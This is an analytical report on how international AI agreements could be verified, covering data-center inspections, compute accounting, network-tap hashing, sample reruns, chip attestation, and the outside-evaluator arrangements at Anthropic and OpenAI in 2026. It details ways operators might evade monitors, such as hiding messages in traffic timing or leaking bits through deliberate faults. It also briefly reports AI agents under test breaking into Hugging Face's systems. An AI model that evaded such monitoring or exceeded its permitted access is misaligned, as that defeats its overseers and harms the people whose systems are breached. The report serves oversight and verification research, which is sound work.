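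In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) takes the most gradual approach. He proposes an international AI agency that would begin with shared standards and safety tests of new models. Trial audits of data centers would come in the last of five phases. Even then, inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the remote monitoring equipment. Belfield points out that the IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until 13 years after it was founded.

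Belfield also proposes a penalty that is available under the MIRI draft only through its Council. Under a companion agreement, members would sell advanced chips only to countries that complied with the agency's rules, and a country that returned to compliance could buy again. Chips become outdated within a few years, so losing access would hurt fairly quickly. The threat would be much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or against China, which is building its own chip industry. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, and such an agency would leave the hardest inspection problem unsolved.

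| Proposal | Main source of assurance | Role of visits | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Constant monitoring of all large clusters | Supervise declared sites and search suspected ones | Immediately for counting chips, if states give access |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A global monitoring network | Follow up anomalies and requests | After a new organisation exists and has calibrated its triggers |
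| Baker and colleagues | Six separate layers | Fit and protect monitoring devices | Soon for whistleblowers and interviews, later for devices |
| Harack and colleagues | Special hardware and a jointly trusted facility | Install and check the hardware | After about five years of serious effort |
| Belfield | Shared standards and remote monitoring | Check random racks at the largest sites | In the last of five phases |

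The MIRI draft would require the most access because it relies least on technology that does not exist yet. If the devices in the other plans worked, a government could accept fewer foreign inspectors. But the longer governments wait for those devices, the more chips there will be to track.

### Finding a site to inspect

A right to inspect any building is of little use if nobody knows which one to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, the size at which satellite searches become reliable. That range is wide even though it covers only buildings labelled as data centers.

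Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They estimate that 16 H100s doing fast, low-precision arithmetic would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, 100 would take about four months. Some of the clusters the draft forbids could therefore do serious damage to the agreement, and nobody may be able to find them.

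The problem would get worse as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued, a cluster of about 370 chips could do three years from now what takes 10,000 today. The draft bans research into better algorithms largely for this reason, but checking for such research would be much harder than inspecting a building.

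Infrared sensors can add to satellite photographs by picking up a data center's waste heat, according to Ansari. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers because the images are less robust. Harack and colleagues think a state can use its own intelligence to learn in broad terms how a rival is investing in computing and electricity, but not to learn reliably what the computers are doing.

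*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because a violator could split a training run among sites with only about 5,000 chips each.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that if no new chips could escape monitoring, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement. The hidden stock would then age and lose value. But the first search would be hard. If about a million chips remained unaccounted for, as their figures suggest, a cheat could build a 1,000-chip cluster with only one in a thousand of them.

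Future chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The time each answer took would limit how far the chip could be from that server. A reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds of the server's signal cannot have come from more than 750 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because another device could then answer in its place.

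Even a site's address and owner may not reveal who is using it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research organisation, describes how the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Tencent, also Chinese, agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 advanced chips through a Japanese cloud provider. These arrangements are legal. Article X requires the country where the site stands to admit the inspectors, so Japan would have to open a building because of what a Chinese customer might be doing there. Inspectors would need the customer records as well as the chip register.

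The best leads may come from employees. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and cancels any contract that forbids reporting a violation. A hidden cluster needs builders, electricians and engineers, and a government cannot be sure all of them will keep quiet. But a small cluster needs few people, and in a police state those people may be too frightened to talk.

### Commercial secrets, military work and staff

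Companies will object to foreign inspectors, and such objections have succeeded before. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The hardware checks in a data center should be easier to accept than most inspections, because outside analysts already publish estimates of how many chips the largest sites contain. Managed access suits the rest of the visit fairly well, though the network layout is more sensitive because a competitor could learn from it.

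Military computing is a much bigger obstacle. The MIRI draft allows lighter physical access and more automated monitoring at sites that matter to national security, but it does not exempt them. Governments may want an exemption, given the exclusion that the United States obtained from the Additional Protocol.

A higher compute limit would make military exemptions far less dangerous. Suppose an army rents 2,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a commercial data center and keeps them in a locked hall. Inspectors could measure the electricity going into the hall to confirm that it holds no more than about 2,000 chips. At half speed, those chips would still pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so the army could break the agreement using that hall alone. The same chips would need more than 30 years to pass 10^27 FLOP, so under that limit inspectors could safely stay out of the hall.

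Keeping military and commercial chips in separate buildings would also help, and Harack and colleagues recommend it where possible. Otherwise a government could shield an entire commercial site from inspection by placing a small secret project inside it.

The inspectorate would also need many more people than existing inspectorates have. If each data center above 10 megawatts had two resident inspectors, as American nuclear plants do, it would need between 670 and 2,650 inspectors. The OPCW has about 100. Moving chips into fewer sites would reduce the number of inspectors needed, but the draft's 16-chip limit would add many smaller sites to inspect.

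Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry about pay, because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to close much of that gap. Even if all 2,650 inspectors earned $500,000, the annual bill would be about $1.3 billion, the 2025 price of some 42,000 H100s, which together have less than 3 percent of the computing power in Colossus 2. Technicians could also do most of the work in the building, such as counting chips and checking seals. The inspectorate would need AI researchers to judge whether an operator's account of its training runs was believable, and many of them would have worked for the companies they inspected or would hope to later.

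## Checking training runs: why a visit is not enough

A forbidden training run can start and finish while inspectors are still waiting to enter the building. For example, 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and averaging 40 percent of that speed, would together do 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter the size of Meta's Llama run, would then take 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours.

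The table shows what this cluster, and another with a tenth as many chips, could do during three waiting periods from earlier agreements.

| Waiting period | Source | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Notice under the Additional Protocol | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 120 hours | 12 hours' notice plus the 108-hour limit for a chemical weapons challenge inspection | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
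| 24 days | Limit on access disputes in the 2015 Iran deal | 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

With 100,000 chips, the operator could finish the 10^25 run within the five days but not within one. With 10,000 chips, the run would take 29 days and outlast all three waiting periods. The compute threshold matters just as much. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24, which the larger cluster would exceed in about seven hours. If the limit were 10^27, the same cluster would need more than nine months to reach it, and a 24-day wait would cover only a twelfth of the run.

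Shorter notice would be of limited help, because a host can start a run long before anyone suspects it. By the time inspectors arrive, the records may have been erased, which is easy to do, although the chips will still be there because they are hard to move. Arriving during the run would help little more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that without special tools, a person standing next to a computer can tell almost nothing about what it is computing.

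Short-notice visits therefore suit undeclared clusters, where the presence of the chips can itself be a violation. At a declared cluster the chips are legal and only their use can break the rules, so a right of access to training runs must include continuous monitoring.

### Accounting for chip-hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the basic method, compute accounting. The operator records what every chip has done and gives inspectors some way to check the records. The operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

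The cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a 10^25 run uses about 6.9 million of them, or just under 10 percent. Inspectors who could account for 95 percent of the hours could rule out such a run in that month. For a limit of 10^24, they would have to account for more than 99 percent. An operator could spread a run over several months, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours from month to month. If 5 percent went unexplained each month, two months would leave enough for a 10^25 run.

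The IAEA already does something similar with nuclear material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 of the agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI. The equivalent of the itemised list of nuclear material at a facility is a confidential inventory of a data center's hardware. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the authority to demand one. Checking what the hardware has computed is harder than listing it. Inspectors can reweigh a store of uranium, but they cannot observe past computing again and have to rely on records of it.

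At sites that only run finished models, inspectors could avoid much of the accounting by insisting on slow cables, which are fast enough to serve customers but not to train large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones leading out of it. Inspectors would not need to see any code. One group could still train a model, but at the speed assumed above it would need more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP and about six years to reach 10^25. The method would not work at a site that is allowed to train large models.

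### Records the operator cannot rewrite

Inspectors can rely on a register only if the operator cannot change it afterwards. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to fix the records without showing them to inspectors. It uses hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the data. The procedure has five steps:

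1. Taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world copy the traffic.
2. A device computes a hash of each piece of traffic.
3. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility.
5. Computers in the facility check the data against the hashes and repeat the work that the operator says produced them.

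If the operator erases or alters a record, it can no longer supply data that match the hash. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026, Cankaya counts a missing record as an outright failure. Under this rule, a host that lost its logs before a visit would incriminate itself rather than just leave the inspectors without evidence.

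Random checks work well against cheating on a moderate scale. If the operator has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 challenges have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. A single stolen or secretly trained model is harder to catch. A model as large as Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of its 405 billion numbers. A busy link of 100 gigabits per second could carry it in about 65 seconds, which is 0.0025 percent of a month's traffic. The same 3,200 challenges would have only an 8 percent chance of hitting part of it, and inspectors would need about 128,000 for a 96 percent chance. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so that many checks would be possible in theory.

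The operator might instead hide a message in the exact timing of the traffic or in unused parts of its address labels. The proposed device would change the timing and overwrite those parts with random numbers. Both sides would help generate the numbers, so neither could choose them.

The taps are meant to prevent the results of a forbidden run from leaving the cluster unnoticed, but they would not stop the run itself. Guards are also needed to make sure that nobody carries out a drive or installs a hidden transmitter. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had a design but no working device. They expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

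### Repeating a sample of the work

A hash proves that the operator has not changed its account of the training run, but inspectors have to repeat some of the training to check whether the account is true.

Inspectors could check a training run using snapshots of the unfinished model. *A New Model for Compute Center Verification* describes a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that all advanced chips save such snapshots for inspectors. Inspectors could load one snapshot, apply the data and code that the developer says it used, and see whether they arrive at the next. If a run has 10,000 intervals between snapshots and the developer has lied about 5 percent of them, repeating 60 intervals at random would have a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one lie. This would take 0.6 percent of the computation used in the original run.

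An honest repeat of a computation may not match the original exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that controls the order of addition and gets identical results from several types of Nvidia chip. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a method that tolerates small differences and measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output, since a more predictable output leaves less room for a hidden message.

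The harder question is who owns the computer that repeats the work. The operator would worry that an inspector's computer could copy its secrets, and the inspectors that the operator's computer could report false results. Harack and colleagues consider putting their jointly trusted data center on neutral ground. Cankaya would keep the work inside the inspected site, so that no confidential data leave it, even encrypted. Each side would install its own computer in an isolated room, both computers would receive the same records, and a result would be released only if their outputs matched.

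Some disagreements will be innocent, because a stray cosmic ray can flip a digit in a chip's memory and checking software has bugs. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every error as a violation, but a cheat could exploit a habit of dismissing errors as faults. The two sides would have to learn beforehand which errors are common and agree on steps for investigating the rest. A visit could be one of those steps, and inspectors would also have to visit to check the cables, seals and monitoring equipment.

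Cankaya thinks imperfect monitoring can be enough. A government cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time, and it should be deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The penalty may be the weaker part of this argument. Syria and Iran were both found non-compliant, and inspectors still did not get the access they wanted. Even near-certain detection deters little if the violator expects a veto in the Security Council.

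### Chips that report on themselves

With hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it has loaded, and an inspector can check that statement remotely. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, including the H100, already have a version of this called confidential computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive.

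Baker and colleagues think that security features inside chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method. But both governments would have to trust those features. China would have good reason to suspect an American design, and the United States could not rule out that a chip had been altered in China. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also writes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

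He therefore recommends that researchers give such chips a low priority. In his design, both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope. His position is the stronger one for an agreement within the next few years, because even a trustworthy new chip would do nothing about the millions already installed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested a compromise in 2024, a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an existing chip and checks its memory against the declared work. It estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but in mid-2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the design of tamper-proof enclosures as an open problem.

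Power meters are much simpler, but they measure electricity use rather than computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) assumes a perfectly accurate meter that is impossible to forge. Even then, the operator controls how much energy each operation uses, how much the idle equipment draws, and how the chips divide their time between declared and secret work. An operator might run a declared job more efficiently than inspectors expect and use the saved electricity for something else. The meter also cannot confirm that the declared job ran, so inspectors would still have to rerun samples of it.

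Researchers are now studying a finer signal, the current flowing into each chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of recordings from Nvidia H200 chips in which some training is hidden among ordinary customer requests. Detecting this hidden training is a more realistic test than identifying training that no one is trying to hide.

| Method | State in late 2026 | What is missing |
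|---|---|---|
| Hashed records from network taps | Published designs | A working device, and serious attempts to defeat it |
| Repeating samples of the work | Detailed plans | A facility or a pair of computers that both governments accept |
| Hardware attestation | On sale for less sensitive work | A chip that rival governments both trust |
| Power and current sensors | Basic meters exist, and finer analysis is at the research stage | Separate proof that the declared work ran |
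| Slow cables between groups of chips | Possible with minor changes to existing equipment | A version for sites that train large models |

Experts disagree about how soon these methods could be used. In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the division of computing power between training and running models among the things governments could verify "today or in the near future". Harack and colleagues were more pessimistic, but they assumed a determined state with military secrets. The board's view is easier to defend for companies that mostly cooperate.

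### When the evidence is also the secret

Better equipment would not remove the political obstacle, which is older than AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why two rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons when doing so could save them both money. They argue that monitoring has to make a state's weapons transparent enough to reassure the other side without making the state itself less secure. If reassuring the inspectors requires showing them more than the host safely can, the two sides cannot make a deal even when both would prefer one. The American retreat from anytime-anywhere inspection in 1987 fits this account well.

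*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies technologies with both civilian and military uses. According to War on the Rocks' summary of the paper, the problem's severity depends on how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart and how deeply the technology is mixed into civilian industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian purpose. But a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it is full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

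Satellites can find a large data center, as they can a missile silo, and engineers can count its chips. But like a fermenter, it has both civilian and military uses, and one cluster may serve scientists, shoppers, spies and soldiers in the same week. An inspector checking whether a training run had stayed below a limit might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did military work. An evaluator inside an AI company can read the records, but no government would give a rival's inspectors the same freedom.

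The War on the Rocks article's answer is filterability, which means keeping the proof of compliance separate from everything else. It tests the idea on an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for managed access when it found a discrepancy.

The article also argues that progress on one part of the problem can make another part worse. AI systems that are better at detecting a forbidden run are also better at drawing conclusions from harmless data. A long series of simple confirmations could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and future systems might extract more from the same stored data. Cankaya treats the second possibility as an advantage, because inspectors could return to old records with better software and a cheat would have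 to guess what that software would notice. But it would also give an honest host a reason to refuse. Cankaya's design reduces the danger by leaving the full records with the host, although a store of everything a laboratory had computed would tempt thieves.

How much secrecy a government will give up also depends on politics. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. If she is right, governments might accept some monitoring before engineers have fully solved the secrecy problem, or reject a monitoring system that works.

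### A shroud for a model's weights

A sheet over an aircraft's cockpit works as managed access because the secret is in the cockpit and any chemical weapons would be under the wings. An AI company's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. But inspectors may need those same weights as evidence of which model came out of a declared run.

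In the designs described above, a hash replaces the sheet. It conceals the weights and, unlike a sheet, prevents the company from substituting a different model later. Repeating the work in an isolated room is like the air sample a host might offer instead of a visit to a locked laboratory, and choosing records at random is like choosing rooms at random.

The comparison fails on trust, because both sides can see that a sheet covers a cockpit, but neither can see what a computer in an isolated room is really doing. Cankaya admits that a malicious computer could leak one bit of information (a single yes or no) each time it deliberately caused a fault. A model the size of Llama 3 405B has about 6.5 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it this way, but 256 faults could reveal a typical encryption key. He therefore proposes a fixed allowance of faults, beyond which the two sides would investigate.

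Cryptography may eventually make the isolated room unnecessary. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains that one side can run agreed code on its private data and the other can verify the result without seeing the data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of some computations, but Cankaya treats such proofs as a second option until they mature.

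How much a host has to reveal also depends on the rule. Cankaya thinks checking only the size of training runs would miss too much, because governments may also want to ban certain uses of a model, so his system could identify every piece of work. The agreement imagined in War on the Rocks would require establishing only whether anyone has carried out a large undeclared run. It would catch fewer dangers, but governments could probably accept it sooner.

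Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these choices together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) proposes turning broad goals into specific claims that the other side could check. It distinguishes oversight, proof and infrastructure as three approaches that could complement each other. The methods in this section fit these headings fairly naturally, since visits and audits are oversight, repeated work and cryptography supply proof, and network taps and attesting chips are infrastructure. The paper does not commit either government to anything, and it says the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

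Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and teams that try to defeat the monitoring equipment. Britain did something similar when it held practice inspections at its own military sites. A company could fit taps to one working cluster and let outside experts try to smuggle a model out undetected. Because the experts would have a real model to smuggle, the trial would also show how often inspectors caught them, which the British exercises could not.

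## What access governments and AI companies have accepted by late 2026

No government appears to have offered foreign inspectors entry to a data center. Several have passed laws that let their own officials examine AI companies, mostly after a model is on sale. Two American companies have invited outside evaluators into their offices. On paper, those evaluators can see more of how a model is trained than the laws entitle an official to see, but the companies chose them and can end their access.

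### Powers under domestic law

The European Union has the strongest legal power to inspect AI so far. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models offered in the EU, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines. China has had the power to inspect since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect.

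| Feature | EU AI Act | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Commission decides, if a developer's documents leave doubts about compliance or if it wants to investigate a serious risk. | Regulators decide. |
| Stop | The developer can go to court but has no veto. | The company must cooperate. |
| Places | The model, through a remote connection or other technical means, and its source code | Training data, the labelling of that data, and algorithms |
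| Notice | The Commission sets a deadline in each request. | No fixed period |
| Withholding | Officials must protect trade secrets. Models solely for military use are exempt. | Officials must protect trade and state secrets. Services closed to the public are exempt. |
| Refusal | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A warning, then suspension of the service |

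The European Commission can require an American company to provide access to a model it trained in Texas, without sending anyone there, because the company wants to sell the model in Europe. This access requires neither a treaty nor the Security Council. But a company could avoid giving access to its best model by keeping it off the European market and using it elsewhere.

Neither power is designed for a training run in progress. The AI Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 FLOP, so officials may learn of a run before the model is released. But a large cluster can finish a run of that size within days, so the notice could arrive after the run ends.

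In China the duties fall on whoever provides a service to the public. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that regulators can still scrutinise how the company trained the underlying model, but that no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. Zhao adds that a company that only releases a model's weights for download may not count as providing a service. A Chinese standards committee has published a safety framework that calls for developers to validate safety during training and lists risks such as models that deceive their evaluators, but the framework is only guidance.

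American states have so far relied mainly on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies ways to check their claims. It notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Illinois will add annual audits from 2028, which should give outsiders a closer look, but an auditor who comes once a year will mostly be reading about training runs that ended months earlier. California has also pursued a registry of auditors, which can help a company or an agency find a qualified auditor but does not give auditors access to companies.

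Investigators can sometimes obtain more than inspectors, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records and an invited evaluator cannot. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an industry-wide investigation. Courts act only after something has gone wrong, though, and a lawsuit can take years.

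### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei described this as the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and Anthropic committed to it unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same.

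This would have been a large change. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that, as recently as June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what the nonprofit published about its evaluation of an OpenAI model. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the new evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

Anthropic then gave way on the main point, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The fullest public account of these is by Apollo, which studies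 whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months.

| Feature | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic invited METR to make continuing assessments. | OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims for Apollo to test. |
| Stop | Anthropic can withdraw the access. | Access covers only agreed models and periods, and the pilot ends after four months. |
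| Places | Internal systems, roughly as open as they are to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Relevant code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models |
| Notice | None, since the team has desks and company laptops | None for agreed material, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved |
| Withholding | Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of models | Whatever OpenAI judges too sensitive or impractical to share, but not evidence that is merely unfavourable |
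| Refusal | METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. | Apollo can publicly explain what limited its work. |

These terms are better than any treaty's in two respects. The evaluators need no notice because they are already in the building, and they can talk to the people who run the training. A published complaint is a mild penalty for a refusal, but it may hurt a company that wants customers and regulators to trust it.

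The arrangement's weakest feature is that Anthropic can end it. Amodei and Anthropic compare it with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot dismiss them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this objection and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to the people it is checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms. The publication rights METR obtained address part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

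Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. Yet it pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as an evaluator in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such ties. UNSCOM faced similar doubts about its independence because it relied on governments for help.

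Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get much less access than METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers. The lowest includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

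### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

Altman promised "employee-like access", but several researchers say OpenAI has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

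Under the rule on interviews, Apollo may not publish anything it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm a statement. An employee who wants to report a problem therefore has to expect that management will hear about it, which an inspector's private interview is supposed to prevent.

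OpenAI's staff had a recent reason to be careful about talking to outside evaluators. In October the company fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even an unfounded suspicion would make staff less willing to talk.

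The other agreements are narrower in time or purpose. Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the tests the company uses to detect deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the program as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he does not think it fulfils Altman's promise.

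METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to inspecting a training run. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. It will receive a sample of the unfinished versions of the model saved during the run, records of what the model did, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring systems. It will set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

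An inspector under an AI agreement would want much of the same material, but for a different purpose. METR is looking for signs that the model misbehaves, whereas under most of the draft treaties an inspector would first establish how much computation a run used and whether anyone had secretly carried out another. METR's job does not include accounting for every chip OpenAI controls, and a team that sees one selected run cannot rule out another.

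Evaluators could also find it harder to publish findings about compliance with a computing limit than findings about a model's behaviour. Anthropic lists information about its computing and training as too commercially sensitive to release. An evaluator might know that a training run had passed 10^26 FLOP and still be unable to publish the number. It could perhaps report only whether the run was above or below an agreed limit, which would be enough for most treaties.

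### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Each company chooses its auditor and negotiates the terms, so the accord does not specify most of the six features. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and has shown little interest in adding rules.

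OpenAI says that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. This may well be true, because the accord asks for less than Altman had promised two weeks earlier. A weak common standard can help a company justify retreating from its own stronger promise, but it can also bring in companies that had promised nothing. The accord extended the idea from two companies to six. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written the day after the signing, warned that the assessments might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if nobody acted on their findings.

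### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met in Washington in late September. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date. It also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, as the Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) points out.

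As described so far, the channel would let each government decide when to report, and neither could check the other's account, so it is not a form of inspection. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of its AI agents, the United States would learn through it only what Beijing chose to report. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if one country's agents broke into the other's networks and the break-in looked like a deliberate attack.

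*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to go slightly further, with the two sides exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would cover testing methods but not the models themselves. It could still help with later inspections, because inspectors from the two countries would find it easier to agree on a result if their governments already tested models in the same way.

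Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer, with Xi calling for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions inspection. A promise about military decisions would be among the hardest to verify, because the evidence would be inside command systems that no army shows to a rival.

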